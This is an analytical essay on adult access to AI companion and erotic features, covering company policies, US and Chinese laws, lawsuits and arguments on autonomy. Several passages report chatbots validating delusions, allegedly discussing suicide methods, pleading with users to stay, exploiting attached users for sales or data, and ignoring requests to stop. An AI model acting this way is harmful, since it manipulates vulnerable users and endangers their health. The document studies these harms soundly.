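Among the large AI developers, xAI has promoted sexualised companionship most openly. Its "companion mode" lets Grok users talk to characters such as the flirtatious Ani (Fortune, 2025). Replika is also meant for adults, and in March 2023 it restored erotic role-play for users with older accounts.

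Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits erotic chats, even for adults. Google's policy on generative AI prohibits sexually explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in October 2025 that Microsoft would not offer simulated erotica.

Character.AI falls between these two groups. It bans pornographic content but hosts many romantic characters, and in November 2025 it ended open-ended chats for users under 18. In August 2025, Reuters reported on leaked internal Meta guidelines that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta then removed that passage, and in January 2026 it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters.

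Policies like these usually ban explicit sex, but many general assistants still offer adults affection, memory and voice. In the British trial of warmer and colder chatbots, warmth alone made people more attached, without any sexual content. A ban on erotica may help a company avoid trouble over pornography, but it does little to prevent people from becoming dependent on a chatbot that says it missed them.

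### Laws that protect all users

Five recent laws matter most for what adults can use. Three apply to users of any age, and the other two are meant to protect minors but also affect adults.

| Law | In force | What it means for adults |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Reminders that the chatbot is not human; referral to crisis services |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | A notice if the chatbot could pass for human; referral to crisis services |
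| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | A ban on inducing dependence; reminders after two hours; help in a crisis |
| New York, S9051B | 1 January 2027 | No companion or sexual features without an age check |
| California, SB 1119 | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | An age check, or the limits designed for children |

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. Companies must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct the user to crisis services (Flack Broadcasting, *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*). They must also remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and the fines go toward suicide prevention (WSHU, 2025).

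California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), is similar, but its disclosure rule is weaker for adults. It requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, so an adult who signs up for an app that clearly calls itself an AI companion may never see one. Companies must also have a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not prohibit companies from offering adults erotic role-play.

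Reminders that a chatbot is an AI address a misunderstanding that many attached users don't have. Ms. A knew how language models work before she became delusional, and people who felt very close to their AI companions did not, on average, believe the companions could feel. A reminder may still help someone who is becoming unsure what the chatbot is, but it is less likely to help someone who knows it is software and can't stop talking to it.

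From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the state will publish data from those reports. Companies will count referrals rather than people, so someone in repeated crisis could be counted dozens of times. A company with a more sensitive detector will also report more referrals than one that misses most crises. A high count therefore doesn't show that a product is dangerous.

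### China's rules on emotional dependence

China goes further than either state in limiting how a chatbot may treat an adult. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, five government bodies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction through text, images, audio or video. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve such interaction.

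The measures forbid providers to flatter users excessively or to induce emotional dependence or addiction in ways that damage their real relationships. They also forbid emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. The Chinese newspaper Economic Information Daily (2026) lists these bans, which apply to users of any age. Hong Kong China News Agency (2026) reports that providers also may not make it a goal of their service to replace social contact or control users psychologically.

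In China, companies must send users a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use, show a pop-up when they detect signs of dependence, and intervene in cases of extreme distress, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that minors may not have virtual romantic partners or relatives. Adults can still have an AI partner, as long as the company doesn't cultivate dependence.

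A two-hour session threshold misses some people who may be at risk, because frequent users don't always have long sessions. Someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes ten times a day would never see the reminder. Detecting dependence from behaviour could reach such users, but it would also produce false alarms. These do little harm if they only trigger a pop-up, but a mistaken block could cut someone off from a companion they use without any trouble.

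The bans on flattery and dependence more closely target the behaviour that worries researchers, but companies cannot be sure what terms such as "excessive" cover. Some avoided the problem by withdrawing features. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen removed user-created agents before the rules began. Xinhua reports that Yuanbao, another major platform, suspended its agent features. Adults presumably lost the companions they had built on these services, even though the rules do not ban companions for adults.

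### Child protection laws that reach adults

A law that protects only minors can change a product for everyone, because the company must either check ages or treat all users as possible children. California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, gives companies this choice. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the main protections for children to all of them.

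Under those protections, an adult's chatbot would not carry over memories from earlier conversations or send push notifications. Sessions would be limited to one hour and total use to two hours a day. The company would also have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, flattering the user excessively or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. An adult could change the time limits or the memory setting only if the company actually knew that the user was not a child.

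Most companies will probably prefer to check ages. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that under SB 1119, a company that identifies and excludes minors only has to check ages and publish how it does so. It does not have to carry out the risk assessments and independent audits required of companies that admit children. For a business that sells erotic companions, the cheapest way to comply is therefore likely to be an adults-only service, whose features the law would not affect. Companies that make general assistants such as ChatGPT have a harder choice because they want teenage users. The law probably covers some of these assistants, since it applies to any chatbot that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations.

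The age check may be easy for most people. From 2027, operating systems in California must collect a user's age during account setup and pass an age bracket to apps. The chatbot company can rely on this signal without asking for ID. But the signal is tied to the account, so a teenager using a parent's tablet could appear to be an adult.

Websites will need another method. California's proposed rules allow companies to estimate age from a face, check a government ID, or use cryptographic proof that reveals only whether someone is a minor. They do not accept a user's own statement of age. Colorado also requires age estimation for publicly available conversational AI, and its draft rules accept largely the same methods.

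### New York's ban on companion features without an age check

New York's second companion law, S9051B, makes it illegal to provide "unsafe AI companion features" to any user in the state unless the company has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) therefore withholds these features from unverified adults as well, though news reports have mostly described the law as a ban for children.

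The features include suggesting that the chatbot is alive or has emotions, implying a personal relationship with the user, offering personal opinions, flattering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and producing sexually explicit content. They also include using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before. For example, if a man in Buffalo tells a chatbot about his divorce on Monday and returns on Wednesday, the chatbot may not use what he told it unless he has passed an age check.

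The law covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, not just companion apps. Customer service bots and technical assistants are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics, so general assistants aren't exempt. Many adults in New York who have never wanted a companion may therefore face an age check or get a more impersonal chatbot without memory of their private lives.

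Companies may accept a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be a minor. They must offer more than one way to prove age, including at least one that does not rely on government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must also delete the information used for the check as soon as it is over, unless another law requires them to keep it. These rules matter for people with AI partners. Several told researchers that they hid the relationship, and people who do so may be unwilling to upload a driving licence to the app.

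The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The state may also demand the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully collected data, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). Penalties this large give companies good reason to interpret the law cautiously, but some of its terms are hard to interpret. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, says in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) that several categories are broadly worded or undefined. It is unclear, for example, whether "That's a great question" counts as flattery, or whether recommending one novel over another is a personal opinion.

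Any adult who passes the age check, even a vulnerable 19-year-old, can use every feature on the list that is otherwise legal, including erotic role-play. The law can therefore do little for adults who are becoming dependent or delusional, beyond making the features slightly harder to reach.

### Congress, the European Union and Italy

The states have acted partly because the US Congress has done little to regulate AI, as Levy reported in late October 2026. President Trump has also warned states against making their own rules. The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. For adults, it would have much the same effect as the new state laws.

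The European Union has no law specifically for companion chatbots. Its AI Act requires companies to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. The act also bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A companion that uses guilt to keep a dependent user talking might fall under this ban, but a regulator would have to show both the manipulation and the harm. The farewell experiments described earlier do not show the harm, because they measured how long people stayed and not whether anyone became ill.

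Italy has acted against Replika under data protection law instead. The Italian data protection authority issued an emergency order in February 2023, which led Replika to remove erotic role-play. In April 2025, it fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective way to check their ages. Unlike the claims in most of the lawsuits, these are official findings, but they concern privacy and minors' access. The authority did not have to decide whether Replika harmed anyone's mental health.

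### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

Families and users have sued chatbot companies mainly for failing to make their products safe or to warn about the risks. A complaint contains only one side's account, and a settlement usually doesn't establish whether that account was true.

The first widely reported case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI persona. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed without deciding whether the claims were true. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no court will rule on what caused his death.

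By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a user's death, according to The Next Web. The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times. OpenAI denied in a court filing that it was responsible for his death.

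Other suits involve adults with delusions. Allan Brooks, the Canadian father whose question about pi led to 300 hours of conversation, sued OpenAI in November 2025. His case is unusual because he survived, recovered his judgement and can testify about how the chatbot affected him. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid belief that she was plotting against him.

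These cases could affect what companies offer adults even if none reaches a verdict. In March 2026, OpenAI told investors that the lawsuits were among the top risks to its business. A company can respond by making its chatbot safer or by withdrawing features that help some users and harm others.

### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits in state courts accusing OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves, while appearing agreeable and compassionate. Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information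 and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It added that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. The average could be that low even if a small number of teenagers spent hours on it every night. The figures are also not evidence against the claim that OpenAI deceived adults.

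The states may have an easier task than the families, because under consumer protection law a state can often win by showing that a company misled the public about its product, without proving that the product made a particular person ill. Internal tests, staff warnings and the council's objections could be relevant to what OpenAI knew, though it never released adult mode to the public.

A settlement could also impose rules that no legislature has passed. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The measures bound only Meta, which then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI wants to avoid that position and has called for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

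## Does adult autonomy justify offering these features?

Autonomy is a good reason to let adults fall in love with a chatbot or write sex scenes with one. It is a weaker reason to let companies sell any intimate product they like, because a company can design a chatbot in ways that make it harder for people to choose freely. The argument for permission runs as follows:

1. Competent adults may take risks that fall mainly on themselves.
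2. An intimate relationship with a chatbot is a risk of that kind.
3. The harm is not grave or common enough to override people's choice.
4. Companies may therefore offer intimate features to adults.

### The case for letting adults choose

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic defence of letting adults take their own risks. Mill wrote that others may advise a person, and even press their advice on him, but that he is "the final judge" in his own concerns. Mill thought people's mistakes did less harm than letting others force their idea of what is good on them.

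OpenAI used similar language well before Altman promised erotica. Nolan reports that in February 2025 it relaxed its rules on sexual and violent content and called this a move away from "AI paternalism". Some users make the same argument. After OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and another compared the company to a tyrannical parent, according to Lai. Wu studied a larger collection of posts, 27,560 of which contained a specific demand. In about 20 percent of these, users wanted more control over which model they use, and in 13 percent they objected to stigma, such as portrayals of users as addicted or delusional. These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet tested its accuracy on these categories.

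*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that romantic chatbots may also support people who would otherwise have nobody, such as those with severe social anxiety, a history of trauma or no potential partner nearby. A therapist quoted in TechRadar's *‘No wonder people are turning to it’* warns that banning companions could make loneliness worse. The trials give little reason to expect lasting relief, but the argument for allowing these features doesn't depend on it, since adults don't have to prove that a romance novel will improve their lives before they buy it.

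Civil-liberties groups also make a legal argument. FIRE, a US free-speech organisation, argues in *Same old playbook, new target* that a prompt is the user's speech and a chatbot's design is the developer's. On this view, the First Amendment protects both from government restriction, but it would not require any company to offer erotica.

### Can it be right to protect competent adults from themselves?

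The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that the state should never make something a crime merely to protect competent adults from their own voluntary choices. Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, replies that no right is that strong. A law that makes drivers wear seat belts takes away far less control over their lives than one that dictates their religion. When interference takes away little control and prevents enormous harm, Arneson thinks it can be right even if the person has chosen freely.

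His reply is convincing for seat belts, but it doesn't justify a ban on AI partners. A reminder to take a break after two hours is like a seat belt, since it takes the user a few seconds. Forbidding someone to have an AI partner is closer to telling them whom they may love, and nobody has shown that a ban would prevent enormous harm.

Feinberg's position also allows some regulation, because it concerns the criminal law. According to Arneson, Feinberg accepted that a government might set taxes partly to discourage people from harming themselves, for example by smoking. Warnings, default settings and reporting duties for companies restrict users even less than a tax does.

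### When illness or dependence impairs the choice

Feinberg did allow soft paternalism, which means interfering with a choice only when it is uninformed or involuntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Mill's example of a damaged bridge. If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. Mill made an exception for children, delirious people, and people in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents clear thinking.

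That exception applies to a manic man who has not slept for two nights and is planning with a chatbot how to spend his savings, but not to most users. OpenAI estimates that about one ChatGPT user in 1,400 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A ban based on impaired judgement would therefore restrict about 1,400 people for each one whose judgement seemed impaired.

Soft paternalism works better for particular decisions than for whole products. As Arneson explains, Feinberg thought a choice could fall short of fully voluntary because of pressure, a factual mistake, strong emotion, poor reasoning or haste. How voluntary a choice has to be depends on how serious and irreversible the possible harm is. An adult needs little reflection to start an erotic scene that they can close at any moment, but much more to stop antipsychotic medication because a companion approves. A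 company could allow the scene and still have the companion question the decision about medication.

Consenting once, at the start, is not enough. Someone who turns on a romantic mode while well may become manic three months later, and their earlier consent does not show that they are still choosing freely.

Dependence is harder to judge. Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking even though they know older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, their choice still counts as voluntary, and so would the choice of someone who will one day regret five years with an AI partner. The case is different when a person wants to stop now and cannot. *Technically Love* describes Reddit users who ask for help in relying less on chatbots, in posts such as "How to stop using c.ai to cope?" Helping them respects what they want now. A strict daily limit would help some of them,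 but it would also override the wishes of people who chat for hours, still see their friends and do not want to cut down.

### Do people know what they are choosing?

Nobody has measured the risk of psychosis or dependence from an AI partner, so someone considering one can't look it up the way a drinker can look up the risks of alcohol. People can still consent to an unknown risk, but only if they know it is unknown. Mill supported warning labels on poisons because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that a substance is dangerous. An honest label for an AI partner might read, "Some users have become dependent or delusional, and nobody knows how often this feature was the cause."

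Companies are partly responsible for this ignorance. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that limited access to real conversations holds back independent research on how chatbots and companions affect users. Nolan quotes a lawyer, Jenny Kim, who accused OpenAI of "using people like guinea pigs". Her comparison understates the problem in one respect, because people in a medical trial sign a consent form and researchers record what happens to them.

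Some risks are also hard for users to foresee. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Someone who picks a more affectionate personality probably wouldn't expect it to be less accurate. Warmth doesn't have to make a model less reliable, since Claude's replies to the fictional user Lee were the warmest in that study and among the safest. But a company that sells a warm chatbot should test whether it makes more of these errors.

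When a chatbot tells attached users that it loves them, most know that they are talking to software, and many would say that nobody is deceiving them. Benjamin Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, thinks that knowing this does not settle the matter. A user who spends months with a companion that remembers what she tells it and responds with apparent care will still come to expect commitment and continuity, because the company built the product to have that effect.

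### Attachment and the company behind the companion

Lange's argument rests on the fact that a third party, the company, controls one side of the relationship. The company can change the companion's personality overnight, and the user can't hold the company to account by talking to the companion. Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Christian woos Roxane with words Cyrano wrote. Lange thinks telling Roxane about the arrangement wouldn't solve the problem, because if she complained to Christian, she would be complaining about lines someone else chose.

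Lange draws two conclusions from this. The first is that companies owe something to users whose reliance they have deliberately encouraged. A financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust can't escape his obligations by saying that she chose to trust him or by pointing to a disclaimer in the contract. If his firm wrote the script he followed, the firm has obligations too. The second is that it is wrong in itself for a company to encourage people to expect the commitment of a personal relationship while it keeps the power to rewrite the partner. Novelists also control characters that readers love, but a novel does not respond to the reader for months as a partner would.

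Lange considers this wrong a serious reason against such designs, but one that other reasons can outweigh, so he is not arguing for a ban. His point about reliance is the easier one to accept. A user might reply that she knew the company could change her companion and wanted it anyway, much as people start relationships with partners who may have to move abroad. That reply is reasonable if the company told her beforehand what it might change and how much notice she would get, but weak if she only learned of the change when the chatbot began responding coldly.

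Some designs use people's attachment against them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that once people see a chatbot as a friend, its apparent concern can be used to influence them. The review mentions a companion app in which some chatbots sold services to attached users or collected their personal data. Companies can avoid such tactics. In one app, for example, the companion never pressed users to stay when they said goodbye.

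Respect for autonomy counts against these designs. When a man has decided to go to bed and his companion chatbot pleads with him to stay, the company is interfering with his choice. A rule against such pleading would not be paternalistic, because it would protect that choice.

The rule needs an exception for fiction, because some adults want to role-play with characters who beg them not to leave, such as a jealous vampire. In those cases, the test should be whether the user asked for the behaviour and can end it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, quotes a user whose chatbot openly said it would continue after being told to stop. Adults who enjoy dark role-play also need the chatbot to stop when they tell it to.

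### Harm to relatives and children

The argument for permission depends on the risk falling mainly on the user, which relatives might dispute. Relatives, partners and friends reported a relationship breakdown in 48 percent of the accounts they gave to the Human Line Project. One of the lawsuits against OpenAI concerns a woman whose son killed her.

Mill faced a similar problem with alcohol. He did not want the law to punish drunkenness in general, but he would have put special restrictions on a person already convicted of violence while drunk. He would also have made a man support his children if he had failed to, whether from idleness or another cause. In both cases the law responds to a wrong done to others and leaves alone people with the same habits who have wronged no one. A father who neglects his children for an AI girlfriend has failed in a duty to them. If a man's AI girlfriend only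 hurts his wife's feelings, she may have good reason to leave him, but the law does not forbid everything that hurts a spouse.

A user's autonomy does not excuse a company whose chatbot encourages that user to attack someone, because the victim never agreed to the risk.

Minors are a more common problem for the autonomy argument. Mill's principle never applied to children, and OpenAI's age prediction at one point mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. Jessica Stansbury's *The age of AI companionship is here* (2026) compares companions to driving, tobacco and alcohol, which US law allows only from a certain age. Some minors get around those limits too, and most people do not conclude that adults should lose access to alcohol. But the number of minors who get through matters. An erotic mode inside a general assistant with 100 million users under 18 could reach far more children than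 a separate adult service that few teenagers have heard of.

### Does a right to use something include a right to sell it?

Even if adults should be free to have AI partners, that freedom does not oblige any particular company to provide one. A bookshop may decline to stock erotica without violating its customers' rights, and OpenAI may decline to write it. The GPT-4o user who called choosing whom to talk to a "basic right" has a stronger complaint if the company first encouraged the attachment. Even then, Lange thinks a company need not keep the relationship going forever, though it owes users protections such as fair notice.

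It is harder to say whether people's right to use a product entitles companies to sell it. Mill objected to restrictions on selling poisons because they infringed the buyer's freedom, not the seller's. On that view, a company's claim to sell intimate features would be only as strong as its customers' claim to have them. Mill could not decide whether a society that tolerates gambling must also tolerate people who run gambling houses for a living. He was clearer about alcohol, arguing that sellers are necessary if people are to drink, but that their interest in promoting excess is "a real evil" that justifies restrictions which would otherwise infringe liberty.

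Companion companies can have the same interest. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Mike Elgan (2026) argues that attached users are profitable because they stay longer and don't switch to a rival. He considers the teen version of ChatGPT, which may not claim feelings for the user, an admission that the adult version is harmful. That goes too far, since a feature can be bad for a 14-year-old and acceptable for a 40-year-old. But OpenAI has shown that it can turn these behaviours off, and Elgan is right to ask why adults can't have the same version, since offering it as an option would restrict nobody.

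### What 3,500 additional cases would mean

Suppose a chatbot has 50 million adult users and 0.07 percent of them, or 35,000, already show signs of psychosis in a given week. If adding a romantic mode raises that number by a tenth, another 3,500 people will show such signs, or about one user in 14,300.

To compare this harm with the benefits, suppose that each additional person with psychosis is ill for 180 days, and that the harm of one day of psychosis equals the benefit of 20 days of relief from severe loneliness. These values are invented, as are the increases in the table.

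| Increase in users showing signs | Additional people | Harm, counted in days of relief |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 350 | 1.3 million |
| 10% | 3,500 | 12.6 million |
| 50% | 17,500 | 63 million |
| 100% | 35,000 | 126 million |

If the romantic mode relieves one user in 100 of severe loneliness for a month, it provides 15 million days of relief. That benefit slightly exceeds the harm of a 10 percent increase but is less than a quarter of the harm of a 50 percent increase. If it helps only one user in 1,000, it provides 1.5 million days, and even a 10 percent increase does far more harm than that. Nobody knows which row of the table is right, or whether the lasting benefit is above zero, so anyone who confidently calls the feature safe, or too dangerous to sell, is assuming a number that no study has measured.

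Other effects could matter more than psychosis. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the 50 million users would include 75,000 such people. If the features helped or harmed 5 percent of them, that would be 3,750 people. One woman credits her AI partner with helping to keep her alive, but other users have died while deeply attached to a chatbot.

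A defender of autonomy could reject this whole calculation, since mountaineers don't have to show that the pleasure of climbing outweighs the deaths when each of them accepted the risk. This is a good objection when people know the risk, but the 3,500 would not have known theirs. The risk may also be uneven. If all 3,500 came from the most vulnerable 1 percent of users, the risk in that group would be about one in 143, and everyone else would face none. A warning that gave the average of one in 14,300 would mislead both groups. Protecting the vulnerable group would then make more sense than banning the feature or offering it to everyone on the same terms.

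### Alcohol, gambling and pornography

Legal alcohol sales don't show that adults should be able to buy an AI partner, because governments may tolerate alcohol as an old custom that was hard to prohibit, without thinking it would pass a safety review today. The comparison is more useful for choosing rules. Alcohol has a measurable dose, and people broadly know what too much does, but companionship has no such unit, since an hour a day may be harmless for one person and replace all human contact for another. Mill accepted licences for pubs and rules on opening hours, but he rejected limits on the number of pubs, which he thought treated working people like children.

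Gambling is a closer match for a companion that someone talks to every night, because a betting site can also learn what keeps a customer playing and may earn most from people who want to stop. The incentives differ when users pay a flat monthly fee, since each message then adds to the company's computing costs, whereas a gambler's losses are the casino's income. A company that charges per message, sells gifts for the character or shows advertisements has incentives closer to a casino's.

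A single erotic scene written by a chatbot is best compared to pornography or a romance novel. The content is similar, no memory of the user is involved, and privacy matters a great deal. Someone who accepts written erotica for adults has little reason to object merely because a language model wrote it. That reasoning does not extend to a character that remembers users and says it loves them.

### Options between a ban and a free offer

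A ban on AI partners for adults would need the strongest justification, and several milder measures are available. A government might also want a ban for reasons unrelated to users' health. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Dupré, 2026) links China's rules on emotional dependence to the country's low birth rate. Neither Mill nor Feinberg would have accepted a low birth rate as a reason to restrict anyone's relationships.

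An opt-in setting gives people a chance to consider the risk before a relationship develops. Many otherwise never get that chance. In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, Vera, a 44-year-old woman, told Tait (2026) about her romance with a customised version of Claude. She had started by using AI for tasks like calculating the calories in her dogs' food. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she said. To help someone like her, the setting would have to cover declarations of love as well as explicit sex.

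Requiring users to opt in also reduces the number of people exposed, but perhaps by less than it seems. If 5 million of the 50 million users switch on the romantic mode, and those with signs of psychosis are no more likely than others to do so, 3,500 of them will use it. A 10 percent increase then adds 350 people. If those with signs are three times as likely to switch it on, the increase adds 1,050. Young adults with high psychosis-risk scores were more likely than others to see a chatbot as a romantic partner, so 1,050 may be the closer estimate.

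Limits on claims of sentience are easy to justify because a false claim makes a user's choice less informed. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* recommends telling users that a chatbot has no consciousness or felt sexual desire. Philosophers and scientists still disagree about machine consciousness, so a company could more safely say that a chatbot's declarations of love are not evidence that it feels anything. A character could still declare its love within a story, as long as the chatbot answers honestly and directly when the user sincerely asks whether it has feelings.

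Session breaks could help most at night, since many of the reported cases involve sleep loss. A reminder that the user can dismiss is only a minor interruption, but it may have little effect on someone who is manic. Forced breaks are riskier. FIRE objects on free-speech grounds to a New York bill that would shut down certain companions for 24 hours after a user expressed thoughts of self-harm. The shutdown could also cut people off during a crisis. One user in the study of teenagers had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable.

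Self-exclusion is the restriction most compatible with autonomy, because the user sets the limit. In many countries gamblers can bar themselves from casinos or betting sites, and Feinberg thought that people could legitimately bind their future selves. While well, a woman with bipolar disorder could agree with her psychiatrist that her companion chatbot will stop replying after midnight and that she can't reverse this for a month. But she could open another app within a minute unless companies shared a register of self-excluded users. That register would be a list of people with very private problems.

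Detecting distress allows a company to intervene at the point where Mill would pull the man off the bridge. But it requires scanning intimate conversations, and when signs of distress are rare, many alarms will be false. The response should therefore be mild unless the danger is clear. Users may resent even a mild response if the company hides it. Wu describes how OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. GPT-4o users complained to Fortune that this happened "without consent or notification". A short message explaining the switch would have addressed part of that complaint.

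Adverse-event reporting would require companies to record suspected harms and report them to a regulator, as drug makers do. It would not remove any features, and it would address the lack of information that weakens users' consent. Reports alone could reveal a sudden cluster of harms after an update, but not a 10 percent increase in psychosis, because many cases would go unreported and there would be no comparison group. Bengio and colleagues note that several jurisdictions have begun to set up incident reporting for AI, though it is too early to tell how useful it is.

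Opting in, honest statements about feelings, self-exclusion and incident reporting are the easiest of these measures to defend, because they leave an adult who understands the risks free to have an AI partner.

### Privacy and free speech

Age checks protect children but place some burden on every adult. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, objects that even a narrowed version of the federal GUARD Act would tie the checks to people's real identities. Millions of Americans have no current government ID or no account at a major bank, and others would give up the service rather than hand over such information. Fines of up to $250,000 per violation would also push small developers to block users or remove features whenever the law was unclear. In a letter to a Senate committee, EFF (2026) said that four bills, including the CHATBOT Act, would endanger the privacy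 of all internet users.

The privacy objection is stronger for companion chats than for most products. People could lose their jobs or marriages if a leak linked their names to erotic conversations. Age checks that do not reveal a user's identity would reduce this danger, but they would not solve the privacy problem of monitoring for distress, which requires the company to read what people write.

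Free-speech advocates raise a similar objection to compulsory ID checks. In an article by Miranda Nazzaro, Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, says the checks burden the speech and association rights "of every adult, not just minors". FIRE adds that several state laws with similar requirements for social media have failed, some in court. These are strong objections to government mandates in the United States, but they don't show that a company acts wrongly if it checks ages or limits what its own chatbot says.

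These groups still support some action. EFF accepts that some chatbots have had troubling conversations with vulnerable people, and it prefers targeted enforcement and general privacy laws. EPIC, another privacy group, wants testing requirements and concrete protections for chatbot users that can survive a First Amendment challenge. Companies could meet a requirement to test products before release without checking users' IDs.

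### If careful companies refuse

When a careful company refuses to offer romance, some of its users may go to a careless one. That could put them at greater risk, because chatbots differ widely in how often they endorse delusions. In the replayed conversations of harmed users, GPT-5.4 did so in 1.2 percent of its replies and Grok 4.20 in 62.3 percent.

If a careless app is three times as risky as a careful one, refusal causes more harm than it prevents only if more than a third of the refused users move to the careless app. This calculation leaves out people who would never have sought an AI partner but would try one if it appeared in an assistant they already used. Counting them strengthens the case for refusal. Nobody has measured either group. Only 2.3 percent of the interpretable #keep4o posts that Wu analysed were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. This is weak evidence that few users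 would move, because people who post to save a model are not the ones most likely to leave.

Companies can also abuse this argument, since any of them can point to a worse competitor. It is persuasive only when a company can show that its romantic mode is safer, in long conversations and with vulnerable users, than the apps its customers would otherwise choose.
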